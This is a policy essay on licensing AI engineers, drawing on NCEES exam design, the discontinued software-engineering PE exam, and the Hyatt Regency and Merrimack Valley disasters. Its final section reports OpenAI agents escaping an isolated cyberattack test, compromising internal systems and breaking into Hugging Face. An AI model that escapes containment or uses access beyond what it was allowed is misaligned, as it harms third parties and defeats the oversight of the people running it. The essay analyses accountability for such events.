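NSPE's demand for the same standards as a PE licence implies an examination, but no suitable one exists. NCEES lists 24 PE examinations, on subjects from mining to naval architecture. The closest to AI is computer engineering, since NCEES has discontinued its software engineering examination.

Before NCEES can start designing a new licensing examination, ABET must have accredited at least one degree programme in the subject, and a national professional or technical society must agree to support the examination. At least ten licensing boards must also explain in writing why they need it, show that existing examinations don't cover the necessary knowledge and estimate how many people would take it.

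The design of the examination starts with a survey of what practitioners do. *The Ultimate Test* (Boykin, 2016) describes how engineers rate tasks, skills and areas of knowledge by their relevance to the job. NCEES wants at least 200 responses. A committee then works with a specialist in test statistics to find the highest-rated items, and checks whether engineers in different regions or career stages answered differently. It uses these results to write a test plan, which lists what the examination will cover.

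A survey of AI engineers would record what they do, not what they ought to do. If most of them treat safety testing as somebody else's job, they may rate it as unimportant, and the committee could leave it out of the exam plan. The survey also could not go to licensed engineers, as NCEES's survey for a structural examination did (STRUCTURE magazine, 2003), because there are no licensed AI engineers.

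Experts write questions to fit the plan. Testing bodies commonly try out new questions on candidates without counting the answers, so they can remove any that are confusing or don't separate strong candidates from weak ones. NCEES also reviews questions after an examination. If a question turns out to have two correct answers, candidates who chose either one get the mark.

NCEES requires its question writers and the judges who help set the pass mark to hold active licences. An AI profession would have no licence holders at first, so it would have to choose its first question writers and judges another way. State boards could also start on their own, because they keep the right to run state examinations. According to NSPE, every state did so before 1965, and Iowa's examination in the early 1950s included an oral interview. But engineers who wanted to work in several states had to take several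 examinations, a problem Sharma's federal board would avoid.

NCEES normally does a full revision of a PE examination every six to eight years, and each revision takes 12 to 18 months. That would be too slow for AI. An examination based on a 2016 survey might have covered recurrent networks, then a common choice for language tasks. In 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, but the next survey might not have come until 2024.

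### Setting the pass mark

NCEES bases its pass marks on experts' judgement of the minimum ability a candidate needs, not on a percentage of candidates chosen in advance. It adjusts scores for small differences in difficulty between versions of the test. State law can give this judgement legal force. Florida's *Rule 61G15-21.004. Passing Grade* (2015), for example, adopts the NCEES pass mark for the PE examination and ties it to minimal competence in the discipline.

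A common way to set a pass mark is the modified Angoff method. A panel of experts first agrees on a description of a candidate who is only just competent. For each question, every expert then estimates what percentage of such candidates would answer correctly. The experts usually discuss their estimates and can revise them. The average estimate across all the questions becomes the pass mark.

Here is an invented example with three judges and five questions from an AI examination:

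| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that test data also appeared in the training data | 90% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Choose a suitable measure of accuracy for a rare disease | 70% | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| Decide what to test again before a new hospital uses a tool | 80% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Find out why a training run has become unstable | 40% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
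| Recognise that a model could reveal personal data | 60% | 55% | 50% | 55% |

The five averages add up to 320, which divided by five gives 64%. If the same averages held across a 100-question examination, a candidate would need 64 correct answers to pass. If the panel replaced the first question with a harder one that only 45% of barely competent candidates would get right, the total would fall to 280 and the pass mark to 56%. Candidates would need fewer correct answers because the test was harder, but the standard would be the same.

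When an examination is graded by one total score, a candidate can pass despite doing badly in one subject. NCEES (2026) explains that passing the Fundamentals of Engineering examination shows average minimum competence, not competence in every subject. If 20 of the 100 questions on the AI examination were about safety, a candidate could get all 20 wrong and still pass by answering 64 of the other 80 correctly. A board that wanted every licensed engineer to understand safety would need a separate pass mark for that part.

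An examination may add something to a degree and experience. Wendy Lick, who chaired the committee for the mechanical engineering examinations, told Boykin that people with both had given wrong answers to questions they should have got right. She had volunteered on the examinations for many years and was hardly neutral, and a wrong answer does not prove that someone does bad work. But her observation is a reason not to assume that every experienced AI engineer knows the basics.

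### Whether AI engineering has agreed answers

The pass-mark method can hide disagreement among the judges. If they had estimated 90%, 20% and 10% for the question about the unstable training run, the average would still be 40% and the pass mark would not change, even though they plainly had different ideas of what a competent engineer knows. Discussion might bring their estimates closer, unless the matter is unsettled in the field.

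Choi doubts that AI engineering is a settled field. He finds little agreement about what duties its practitioners owe the public. Engineers choose many of a model's initial settings by trial and error, guided "more by folk wisdom than by scientific understanding". He also considers AI testing immature, partly because models often perform worse in the real world than in tests.

Choi's view is more mixed than Sharma's short account suggests. He asks whether courts should judge AI engineers by the customs of their own field, as they judge doctors. He thinks the need for judgement and the risk of serious harm still count in favour of doing so. He hesitated in 2024 mainly because AI services were not yet essential to society. For the near term he preferred strict liability, under which developers pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. He also expects AI work to be easier to standardise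 than ordinary software development, because engineers usually choose from a narrow range of methods that have worked before and can measure a model's errors more easily.

Sharma argues that licensing is how a field forms its standards. She rejects the objection that AI is too much of an art to license, since people say the same about medicine, accounting and law. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly why they work, and accountants had to adapt their practices when cryptocurrency appeared. In her view, a profession can set minimum standards and forbid the worst behaviour long before it has complete answers.

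This is a good argument for a code of practice, which a board can revise as engineers learn more. Sharma would also accept minority opinions if responsible experts supported them. The argument works less well for an examination, because an examiner has to mark each answer right or wrong. The first AI examination could fairly cover contaminated test data, unrepresentative training data and basic security, where most experts would agree, but not how to prove that a frontier model is safe to release.

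An examination of this kind might have identified some of the people who made basic mistakes in COVID-19 tools. Passing it would be poor evidence that someone was competent to approve a frontier model, and a board that relied on it for that purpose would falsely reassure the public.

### The first licence holders

Under the usual PE route, a student who starts a four-year degree in 2027 would graduate in 2031 and complete four years of experience in about 2035. A Wyoming board member told Boykin that candidates who pass the examination early, after three years of experience, still have to finish the fourth before they can get a licence. A future researcher who took a five-year doctorate after the degree would qualify in about 2038, even with the shorter two-year experience requirement in the NCEES template law. The architects' route, which Bellack says usually takes over a decade from the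 start of college, would produce its first licence holders in 2037 or later.

Until the mid-2030s, nearly everyone with an AI licence would have to come from the existing workforce. None of the proposals contains a rule for admitting these workers, though it would matter more than the rules for new graduates.

The simplest rule is grandfathering, which would admit people already in the occupation without making them meet all the new conditions. It would keep companies running and supply the first supervisors and exam question writers, but it would also admit the people whose mistakes persuaded Sharma that the field needs licences. Requiring everyone to pass a new exam before continuing to work would stop a great deal of AI development on the law's first day and keep some capable people out, at a cost to the economy. There could be many candidates. Choi cites a 2019 estimate of the world's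 AI workforce that ranged from 22,000, counting highly trained specialists, to 300,000, counting researchers and practitioners in wider technical teams, and the field has grown since.

A compromise would be to give experienced engineers a temporary licence after a review of their past work, and require them to pass the examination within a few years. NiFhaolain and colleagues suggest introducing licensing gradually, beginning with systems that governments buy, so fewer people would need a licence at once.

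Renewal also needs more thought. NSPE wants engineers and AI professionals to keep up with changes in technology and ethics through continuing education, but doesn't specify how many hours. Under the existing system, an engineer who has passed a PE examination cannot take the same one again unless a licensing board requires it. Someone who passed in 2016 may therefore never have been tested on anything invented since. This is tolerable in mechanical engineering, which Lick described as changing more slowly than software. An AI board could require a short test on new methods and recent failures at each renewal, though this would be stricter than the PE standard that NSPE wants to copy.

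## What happened when software engineers were licensed

In 1998 Texas became the first US state to license software engineers, and in 2013 NCEES introduced a national PE examination in the subject. Hardly anyone took it, and NCEES dropped it after the April 2019 sitting. The software licence is the nearest precedent for an AI licence, because much of the work of building AI is software engineering. A large difference is that nearly all American software engineers could work without a licence, while most of the AI proposals would require one for at least some of the work.

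### Texas and the ACM

The Texas board asked two computing societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help it decide what an examination should test. In May 1999 the ACM's council resolved that licensing software engineers was premature and would not solve the problems of software quality and reliability. The ACM withdrew from work on the Texas examination and asked the board to remove the ACM's name from its website. A year later it left a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too concerned with licensing.

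*Not Now, Not Like This*, an article in the ACM's magazine, explains the council's reasoning. Texas officials had told an ACM panel that they wanted to license software engineers to assure public safety, but the panel agreed that no test could identify people whose programs would never endanger the public. Programmers had no equivalent of a building code, or even an adequate vocabulary for discussing whether a program's structure was sound.

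The panel disagreed about whether to help Texas. Some members wanted to, because they thought states would license software engineers anyway, and some hoped that licensing would make the field mature faster. The majority feared that the ACM's help would mislead people into believing that somebody knew how to guarantee safe software.

Several council members also suspected the engineering bodies' motives. Programming was attracting more people than the traditional engineering disciplines, so organisations that relied on licensing fees had a reason to want software engineers as members. That incentive was a fair reason to watch who wrote the rules, but it did not affect whether a licence would make software safer.

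The ACM then set up a task force on safety-critical software, chaired by John Knight and Nancy Leveson. Their paper *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002) describes how the task force consulted NSPE, safety regulators and supporters of licensing before deciding unanimously against using the PE system.

Some of their objections were practical. Half of the FE examination covered general subjects such as chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and studying them would leave little time for computer science. The other half varied by discipline, but a discipline needed at least 100 accredited university departments to get its own version. Knight and Leveson knew of no accredited undergraduate programme in software engineering in the United States. They also doubted that multiple-choice questions could test the skills needed for safety-critical systems. After legal challenges from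 candidates, NCEES had stopped using questions that needed subjective marking.

Accreditation improved later. By 2013 there were 21 accredited undergraduate programmes in the country, but the new examination still attracted very few candidates.

Other objections would have applied even to a well-designed examination. A PE licence usually doesn't specify a discipline, so a licensed engineer's approval of a program would not show that the engineer knew anything about safety-critical software. Programmers were also in short supply, so people would not accept an examination that excluded many of them, but an easy one would do little to improve software.

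Knight and Leveson also pointed out that almost everyone who wrote safety-critical software worked for a company or the government and would be exempt. *Not Now, Not Like This* made the same complaint about Texas, where the licence applied only to consultants. The exemption is a strong argument against the Texas licence but a weaker one against licensing in general, because a legislature could extend the requirement to employees. Knight and Leveson preferred other measures, such as independent inspection and certification of the software itself.

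### The supporters' replies

Dennis Frailey (1999), in *Licensing Software Engineers*, supported licensing with some hesitation. He agreed that a licence could not guarantee good software, but argued that people still valued university degrees and years of programming experience, which could not guarantee it either. He wrote that medical licensing does not stop every incompetent doctor but improves the odds for the patient.

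This is a good answer to the ACM's panel, which had set a standard that no profession meets. Neither side had evidence on the useful question of how software produced by licensed people compares with software produced by unlicensed people.

Frailey also argued that legislators could regulate software engineers whether or not the computing societies helped, and that they might listen to worse advisers. He gave the example of a US state whose senate had passed a bill letting trade schools award engineering degrees, including in software engineering. The legislators had heard mainly from a lobbyist for a trade school programme. The bill failed in the other chamber. His warning has not come true on any large scale, since most American software developers still need no licence.

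David Parnas, a computer scientist who has argued for licensing since at least 2001, accepts part of the critics' case. Parnas (2021), in *Software Engineering*, writes that attempts to list everything a software engineer should know seem certain to fail. The list is enormous and much of it soon goes out of date, partly because it concerns particular tools. He would instead list the capabilities an engineer must have, such as applying basic design principles to a new problem. Universities could then choose how to teach them.

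But Parnas thinks a better list would achieve very little by itself. Professions such as medicine also have what he calls demand-side legislation, which allows only licensed people to provide certain products and services. Without it, he argues, any progress on licensing software developers is "almost inconsequential". He compares developers to electricians, who in many places need a licence to rewire someone else's house, because bad wiring can start a fire.

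Parnas cites the Boeing 737 MAX as evidence that software needs a licensing law. People have blamed the plane's software design for two crashes that killed hundreds. The crashes show how much harm bad software can do, but they are weaker evidence for licensing because Parnas does not show that licensed developers would have designed the system differently.

He also admits that the field still had no agreed list of capabilities in 2021, and that this prevented licensing and accreditation bodies from doing their jobs. Knight and Leveson had likewise found no agreed body of knowledge for safety-critical software nearly 20 years earlier.

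### The national examination

Texas at first licensed some software engineers based on experience alone. It ended this route in 2006, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). Applicants then had to take the PE exam in another discipline until a software exam became available.

To fill the gap, NSPE, the Texas board, the IEEE Computer Society and IEEE-USA, which represents IEEE's American members, formed the Software Engineering Consortium. They began promoting software licensing with NCEES in 2007. Ten state boards wrote letters of support, the minimum NCEES required, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. NCEES then planned its usual survey of practitioners.

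Candidates first sat the PE examination in software engineering in 2013. It lasted eight hours, like most other PE examinations at the time, and tested professional practice in the field.

NCEES counted 81 candidates in the first five annual sittings of the software engineering examination, or about 16 a year. In April 2017, 15 people took it for the first time. NSPE reported that in the same month 317 people took the chemical engineering examination for the first time and 55 took the one in naval architecture and marine engineering, although the United States has far more programmers than naval architects.

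The figure of 81 excludes the last two sittings. For April 2018, NCEES had 19 registrations, while NSPE reported 17 approved candidates. If all 17 took the exam, the total was 98 before the final sitting. The lifetime total was therefore probably about 100, possibly slightly more.

The examination does not seem to have been unusually hard. IEEE-USA reported that 67% of first-time candidates passed it in April 2015, compared with 63% for the electrical and computer engineering examinations. NCEES's *Squared* (2018) reports that 11 of 15 first-time candidates (73%) passed in April 2017, as did three of the five people retaking it. These numbers are tiny, and the people who chose to take the examination may have been better prepared than the average software engineer, but the pass rates make it unlikely that fear of failing kept thousands of people away.

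NCEES reviews any examination that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings. A committee looked at the software examination in January 2018, considered whether the number of candidates could grow, and recommended ending it. The board of directors agreed the next month.

Tim Miller, who ran NCEES's examinations, gave NSPE two reasons for the low numbers. Few software engineering graduates took even the FE examination, so few were likely to take the PE examination years later. State boards also did not regulate the occupation, which made it hard to persuade anyone to take an examination.

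IEEE-USA also thought the FE examination was an obstacle, because many competent software engineers had not studied the subjects it covered. IEEE-USA recommended that those who were prepared for the FE take the PE examination in computer engineering, which includes some software design and quality assurance. That examination also drew few people, with NCEES recording only 46 first-time candidates in the 2016–17 fiscal year.

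### Alberta's dispute over a job title

In Canada much of the argument has been about the word "engineer", which is a protected title. In the late 1990s two engineering bodies sued Memorial University of Newfoundland for running a software engineering programme outside its engineering college. The parties later put the lawsuit on hold and agreed to let a mediation panel decide.

Canadian regulators licensed some software specialists, including about 300 in Ontario by 2002, although most of the Ontario group had trained in related fields such as electrical engineering. The protected title gave them a reason to apply. Getting a licence was also easier than in the United States, because graduates of accredited engineering programmes needed supervised experience and examinations on law and ethics, but not a separate technical examination.

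In Alberta, technology companies and the engineering profession disagreed over who could use the title "software engineer". Provincial law required anyone using it to hold a licence from the Association of Professional Engineers and Geoscientists of Alberta. Companies said this put them at a disadvantage when recruiting, and they asked the government to relax the rule. Bill 7, introduced in November 2023, proposed to let people in software engineering and similar roles use the title without a licence.

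Engineers Canada, the national organisation of the provincial regulators, urged the premier, Danielle Smith, to reconsider. Its chief executive, Gerard McDonald, said that letting unlicensed people call themselves engineers would undermine public trust and compromise safety, according to Thentia's *Engineers Canada opposes changes to use of ‘engineer’ title in Alberta*. He also called the exception a dangerous precedent that could spread to other provinces and to fields such as medicine.

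McDonald's safety argument is weak if the dispute is only about the title. A company could already hire an unlicensed person as a "software developer" to write the same program. Protecting the title helps people who would otherwise mistake a developer for a licensed engineer, but those who hire software engineers are usually employers, who can look at a candidate's work.

A law that protected only the title "AI engineer" would have the same weakness, because companies could give their staff a different title. The AI Architect role proposed by NiFhaolain and colleagues would be harder to avoid, because certain systems would need an Architect's signature whatever the company called its staff.

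### Four reasons for the low uptake

The American record contains several explanations for the lack of interest, and a mandatory AI licence would remove only some of them.

The simplest explanation for the low uptake is that hardly any software work was reserved for licence holders. No general rule required a PE's seal on a program the way states require one on many building plans. Licensing rates in other engineering fields support this explanation. When Knight and Leveson's task force investigated in 2001, about 40% of civil engineers were PEs, compared with 10% of electrical engineers. Both groups could get the same licence, but civil engineers more often design roads and buildings that need a sealed plan. A mandatory AI licence would remove this problem if the law clearly identified the reserved work.

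Many states also had an industrial exemption for engineers employed by companies, as *Licensing professional software engineers* (2014), an article in favour of licensing, pointed out. Most software engineers work for companies, so even a state that treated their work as engineering would usually not require them to be licensed. NCEES has also discontinued its aeronautical, manufacturing and ceramics examinations, and many engineers in those fields probably work for manufacturers too.

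A legislature could allow only licensed engineers to approve high-risk AI and still leave this exemption in place for a company's own products. The law would then apply to a consultant advising a hospital, but not to the employees of the company that trained the model. To cover those employees, the law would have to override the exemption expressly.

The third explanation is that employers did not ask for the licence. Knight and Leveson predicted this in 2002. Employers had largely ignored earlier certificates for software professionals, and they would learn little about an experienced applicant from a test of minimum competence. The low number of exam candidates is consistent with this prediction, but it doesn't show whether employers saw no value in the licence or had no legal reason to consider it. A mandatory licence would create demand either way, but companies that hired licence holders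 because the law required it might look for the cheapest one willing to sign.

Finally, the field disagreed about what to test. NCEES still wrote an examination, and most candidates passed it, but the disagreement may have discouraged people from taking it, especially those who thought the FE examination irrelevant to their work. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the others, because few engineers would have needed the licence even if they had thought the examination perfect.

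Making a licence mandatory would not settle this disagreement and could make its effects worse. Engineers who thought the software examination was badly designed could ignore it, but a badly designed compulsory AI examination could put capable people out of work and give less capable ones the right to approve dangerous systems. Choi's doubts about agreed standards in AI engineering therefore matter more for a compulsory licence than for a voluntary one. The same is true of the FE examination, because an AI licence based on the present PE route would start with that unpopular test.

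### The argument from this history against licensing AI developers

*Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022), by Emily Hadley of the research organisation RTI International, compared nine proposed policies for making AI more responsible. Hadley used the software episode as evidence about AI, and thought the history of software licensing "paints a bleak picture of licensure for developers".

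Hadley rated each policy on the barriers to adopting it, the likelihood of voluntary use, and its potential impact. For licensing or certifying AI developers, she judged the barriers high, voluntary use unlikely, and the potential impact medium. She rated the potential impact of audits before a system's release and accountability after it as high. These ratings are her judgements after reviewing the literature and do not measure what licensing has achieved.

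She rated the impact of licensing below that of audits mainly because individual developers usually have limited influence over their employers and an AI failure can rarely be traced to one person. Neither reason depends on the history of software licensing.

Hadley's account of the history is also less discouraging for a mandatory licence than the word "bleak" suggests. She thinks limited interest outside Texas, generous exemptions and weak enforcement probably held software licensing back. A legislature could change the last two. She concludes that a narrow mandate, covering particular jobs, products or industries, would probably be needed to overcome the barriers.

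The software record is therefore good evidence that AI engineers would ignore a voluntary licence. It is much weaker evidence of how they would respond to a compulsory one. It provides almost no evidence on whether licensed engineers would build safer systems, because so few people obtained a software licence through the examination that nobody could usefully compare their work with that of other engineers.

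Hadley's advice on who should act is harder to reconcile with a mandate. She recommends that Congress and the states not invest in licensing or certifying AI developers, partly because AI products cross borders so easily that different state rules would be frustrating. She would have professional societies take the lead, working with federal agencies on a clear and narrow certification. An agency might, for example, require a certificate before someone could deploy a specific AI technology. That certificate would in effect be a licence, and the agency would need legal authority to require it.

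NSPE, which co-sponsored the software examination, has since called for roughly the kind of mandate Hadley thought necessary, but only for AI that directly affects public safety. NCEES's 2025 position on AI, by contrast, concerns only licensed engineers who use the technology.

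## Signing for an AI system

Few people wanted the software engineering licence, partly because programs rarely needed a licensed engineer's signature. For many buildings, though, the law requires sealed structural plans, and a builder cannot start work until a licensed engineer has signed them. The licence gives the engineer some control over the project, because the engineer can hold it up by refusing to sign. It also gives the engineer a strong reason to check the plans, since a careless signature can end a career.

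Under the 1978 version of Missouri's licensing law, engineers were personally responsible for every document they sealed. Sealing any plan also made them responsible for the whole engineering project, unless they attached a signed statement listing the documents they accepted responsibility for and disclaiming the others. The best-known application of this rule is *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 1988), which arose from one of the deadliest structural failures in American history.

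### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, which had opened about a year earlier. The collapse killed 114 people and injured at least 186.

Two engineers were responsible for the structural design. Daniel Duncan was the project engineer, in direct charge of the work. Jack Gillum, president of their firm, G.C.E. International, supervised Duncan and put his seal on the drawings.

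In the original design, both walkways, one directly above the other, hung separately from six long steel rods that ran down from the ceiling. Havens Steel, the company making the steelwork, had trouble with this arrangement and proposed using one set of rods to hold up the fourth-floor walkway and a second set to hang the lower walkway from it. The joints on the upper walkway would then carry twice the load, because they would support both walkways.

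Duncan approved the change and told an architect that it was structurally sound, but he had not done all the necessary calculations. When a technician at G.C.E. asked Duncan about the rods, he replied that the new version was "basically the same". Federal investigators found that even the original joints had only 60% of the capacity required by the city's building code, and that the change reduced this to 31%.

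The engineers had another chance to find the mistake. The atrium roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship, and the owner and architect paid G.C.E. an extra fee to check the design of the entire atrium. The firm reported that it had checked the walkways and found them satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel.

Duncan and Gillum's main defence was that steel fabricators customarily designed joints like these, and that they had expected Havens to do so. But Duncan's drawings looked like finished designs and left out load calculations that Havens would have needed. Havens assumed the engineers had already designed the joints. According to Tara Hoke (2007), the general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), Havens had passed the detailed drawings to an outside contractor, who also thought the design was complete and did no calculations on the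 joints.

Gillum testified that he could not accept responsibility for drawings by the staff of Havens, the fabricator, because he had no authority over them. The court rejected this objection because he had sealed the plans without a disclaimer, and the statute therefore made him responsible for the whole structural design, regardless of industry custom. That included work by Havens's employees, whom the same statute exempted from licensing.

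After 27 days of hearings, a state commission found both engineers guilty of gross negligence, which it defined as conscious indifference to a professional duty. The licensing board revoked their licences and the firm's certificate. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the revocations in 1988, although it reversed one finding against Gillum because the board had left that charge out of its complaint. The court also held that the engineers could have been disciplined even if the walkways had never fallen. Under a similar rule, an engineer who approved an AI system without checking it could lose a licence before the system hurt anyone.

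The case is strong evidence that a seal can make a named person responsible, but weak evidence that it prevents disasters. Gillum gave the signature the law required without having checked the joints, and 114 people died. He told ASCE that he was responsible for about ten associate engineers, each supervising six or seven projects, and admitted that he could not personally oversee every part of those 60 or 70 projects.

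### Sharma's account of the collapse

Sharma uses the Hyatt case to argue that whoever gives final approval to an AI product should be responsible for all of it, "from data curation to red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Her conclusion is close to Missouri law, but she gets some of the facts wrong.

According to the court record, Duncan, the engineer in charge, approved the change to the walkway. Gillum failed by sealing the drawings without making sure that anyone had reviewed them properly. Sharma instead describes an engineer, absent from the court record, who verbally approved a change to a part of the walkway he was not managing and assumed that the engineer in charge would catch any mistakes.

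She also relies on ASCE's ethics case and does not discuss the state's licensing case. She says ASCE's conduct committee found Gillum "vicariously responsible". According to Hoke, the committee held him responsible for every part of the structural design and recommended expelling him. The society's governing board instead called him vicariously responsible but not guilty of gross negligence or unprofessional conduct, and suspended his membership for three years.

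Missouri's case against Gillum would have supported Sharma's argument better than ASCE's. The state found him grossly negligent, which ASCE's board did not, and took away his right to practise engineering there. ASCE's penalty, the loss of his membership for three years, did not remove that right.

Sharma suggests that a professional association could make the final approver of an AI product responsible for all the work behind it. In Missouri, however, this rule was binding because the legislature had put it in the licensing statute. An AI association would need a similar law to stop an expelled engineer from continuing to work.

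### The Merrimack Valley explosions

Because of the industrial exemption, a company's own plans often don't need a licensed engineer's signature. The exemption drew national attention after a series of gas explosions in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts.

In 2018 the utility Columbia Gas was replacing an old cast-iron gas main. The system's pressure regulators took their readings through sensor lines still attached to the old main. According to ENR's *NTSB Issues Urgent Recommendations After Mass Pipeline Explosions*, when the old main was disconnected, the pressure in it fell, so the regulators opened further and high-pressure gas flooded into pipes meant for low pressure.

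The explosions and fires on 13 September 2018 killed one person, sent 22 to hospital and damaged 131 buildings, according to *Overpressurized Gas Distribution System Caused Explosions, Fires* (2019) from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major pipeline accidents in the United States. The NTSB placed part of the blame on work plans prepared by a field engineer who was not a licensed professional engineer, according to GBH's *Transportation Safety Board Says Columbia Gas Could Have Prevented Merrimack Valley Fires* (2018).

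In November 2018 the NTSB urged Massachusetts to end its licensing exemption for public utility work and to require a professional engineer's seal on the drawings. The recommendation, reproduced in RCP's *DOT Pipeline Compliance News* (2018), covers every kind of public utility. In September 2019, according to NSPE, the NTSB called on all 31 states that exempted gas utilities to do the same for gas projects. CBS News' *NTSB Recommends Stronger Gas Regulations After Merrimack Valley Explosions* includes a complaint that every state required a licence to cut hair, while 31 let unlicensed people design gas systems. NSPE has counted only 16 states with an exemption for public utilities, so it and the NTSB were presumably counting different kinds of provision.

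Six days after the recommendation, Massachusetts Governor Charles Baker (2018) asked legislators to require a certified engineer's approval for risky gas work in *An Act to Ensure the Safety and Soundness*. He signed the Massachusetts Legislature's *Act Further Providing for the Safety of the Commonwealth’s Natural Gas Infrastructure* (2018) on 31 December.

The law is narrower than the NTSB's recommendation. It applies only to gas companies, and only to engineering that the state's Department of Public Utilities thinks could pose a material risk to public safety. Plans for this work must carry a professional engineer's stamp. The company keeps the plans in its own files, where the department can audit them.

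Deciding which work needed a stamp took much longer than passing the law. The Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities' *Order Adopting Final Regulations* (2021) came out just over three years after the explosions. The department's draft rules required the signer to understand the particular company's pipelines and procedures as well as gas systems in general. The draft guidelines prohibited stamps on generic plans. They also required the engineer and the company to make sure a project's steps were in the right order, which Columbia Gas had got wrong in 2018.

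The companies asked to be allowed to seek exceptions for whole types of work, but the department would consider them only for specific incidents. In an emergency, a company could do the work first and get the stamp afterwards. The gas companies wanted to delete a line saying that a loss of business or profits did not count as an emergency, but the department kept it. An AI law would need a similar line, because companies often feel they must release a model quickly just after a competitor does.

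It is uncertain whether a stamp would have prevented the explosions. In its final report, the NTSB gave the probable cause as "weak engineering management", according to NBC Boston (2019), and also criticised the system's inadequate protection against excess pressure. A licensed engineer who knew the network might well have noticed the sensor lines. But a badly managed company could have found a licensed engineer who signed without looking closely, as Gillum did in Kansas City. NSPE, which has campaigned against licensing exemptions for years, does not claim that licensing prevents every accident.

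The Massachusetts law is still a useful model for AI. A legislature could leave the industrial exemption in place for most software and remove it for employees who approve medical AI or frontier models. A regulator could then keep a list of the systems that need a signature. The Massachusetts regulator took more than two years to settle its list for gas pipes, which change far more slowly than AI. An AI regulator should therefore probably start with a short list and expect to revise it often.

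### One signature or five

Suppose a company wants to release a model that detects strokes on brain scans. The work has five main stages, and an engineer could sign for each one.

| Stage | What the engineer would vouch for | What a later signer might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The scans come from patients like those the tool will serve, and doctors have labelled them correctly | Wrong labels, or scans from an unsuitable hospital |
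| Training | The team used the approved data and method, and recorded any problems | Failed training runs that nobody recorded |
| Evaluation | The test patients were not in the training data, and the tool works at several hospitals | Bad results that the team left out |
| Safeguards | The tool rejects unreadable scans, and doctors can overrule it | A safeguard that somebody later switched off |
| Deployment | The hospital's scanners and patients are similar to those in the tests, and someone is tracking errors | A new scanner that the hospital buys after the release |

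A single signature would make one engineer answerable for everything in the table. The patient or hospital would know whom to hold responsible, and nobody could shift the blame to another department. The engineer would also have a reason to check how the stages fit together. For example, the data might suit large city hospitals and the tests might be sound, but the sales team might have sold the tool to a small rural clinic.

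A single engineer could not check all this work personally. Even for a fairly simple medical tool, looking at every label would be impossible, and a frontier model uses far more data and involves far more people. The final signer would have to rely on other people's reports, as Gillum did, and the signature might become a formality.

Five signatures would put responsibility closer to the people who understand the work. The data engineer knows which scans the team threw away, and the evaluation engineer knows which tests it ran. However, the Hyatt walkways failed because two groups each thought the other had designed the joints. Separate AI signatures could leave a similar gap if the data engineer assumed that the evaluation team would test for bad labels and the evaluation team assumed that the labels were correct.

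The best arrangement is probably for an engineer to sign for each stage and another to sign for the whole system. Missouri's disclaimer rule would make this fairer to the final signer, who would be responsible for everything except the parts disclaimed in writing. The law could then forbid the release of any system with a part that nobody had accepted responsibility for. This would expose gaps in responsibility, like the one at the Hyatt, before the public used the system, though it would not guarantee good work.

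The signature would also have to expire when the system changed. Duncan thought two sets of rods were much the same as one, and AI developers can make a similar mistake. Giving a model a new tool may take an afternoon and look like a minor update, but it can greatly increase the damage the model could do. A rule based on the draft Massachusetts guidelines would be stricter still, prohibiting a generic signature for the stroke detector and requiring a new one for each hospital. That would be reasonable for a hospital tool but impractical for a chatbot with millions of users.

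Many AI systems have no equivalent of the minimum strength that Kansas City's building code set for the Hyatt's joints. Investigators could calculate that the finished joints had less than a third of that strength. The Missouri Court of Appeals held that, given the statute and the code, the commission did not need expert evidence on what engineers considered acceptable practice. Choi's doubts about agreed standards apply here too, because a board cannot easily discipline someone for approving an unsafe model if experts disagree about how to measure its safety. The court also held that engineers must take more care when their designs could do more harm. Under that principle, engineers would need to take the most care with frontier models, for which they have the fewest agreed tests.

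### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident is a good test of these signature rules because it happened inside a leading company, during work meant to improve safety.

*OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test* (Underhill, 2026) reported on 22 July that OpenAI had acknowledged the breach. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) followed on 27 August, covering the technical report OpenAI had since released.

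According to OpenAI's report, the company was running routine tests of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had disabled some safeguards to measure their true abilities. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got out and broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI described their actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. An internal research model carried out much of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

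The intrusion into Hugging Face in July followed two warnings. In May, agents had communicated with one another in ways that OpenAI did not expect. In early July, they had compromised part of OpenAI's internal systems and caused an outage.

OpenAI was the responsible party in the ordinary sense, since it chose the tests, ran the environment and decided to disable the safeguards. Hugging Face was a victim. Under a personal licensing scheme, a named engineer at OpenAI who had approved the arrangement would also be responsible.

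But a signature required only at release would have made no difference to the internal research model, because OpenAI was not releasing it. Sharma wants a tribunal to penalise the engineer whose approval lets a faulty product "enter the public domain", which this model never did. Her exemption for research laboratories might also have covered the whole test. As written, her proposal might not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, even though Gosier's article uses that intrusion to introduce it.

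OpenAI also said that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If that is right, the released products were better protected than the test, and a law that dealt only with releases would have applied to the safer part of OpenAI's work.

A signature for the evaluation stage would have been more useful, because an engineer would have had to confirm before the test that the environment was properly isolated and that other protections made up for the disabled safeguards. This signature should cover the whole test, including the network. If two engineers signed separately, the one responsible for the test might rely on the network to contain the agents, while the one responsible for the network might not know how capable the agents were.

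This initial signature probably would not have prevented the intrusion. The agents escaped through a weakness that nobody at OpenAI had known about, so a careful engineer might have approved the test in good faith. The case for a signature is stronger after the outage in early July. If the earlier approval had expired at that point, a named person would have had to decide whether to continue, knowing what the agents had already done. That person might still have said yes, because internal systems often fail for harmless reasons and a warning is easier to recognise after the disaster.

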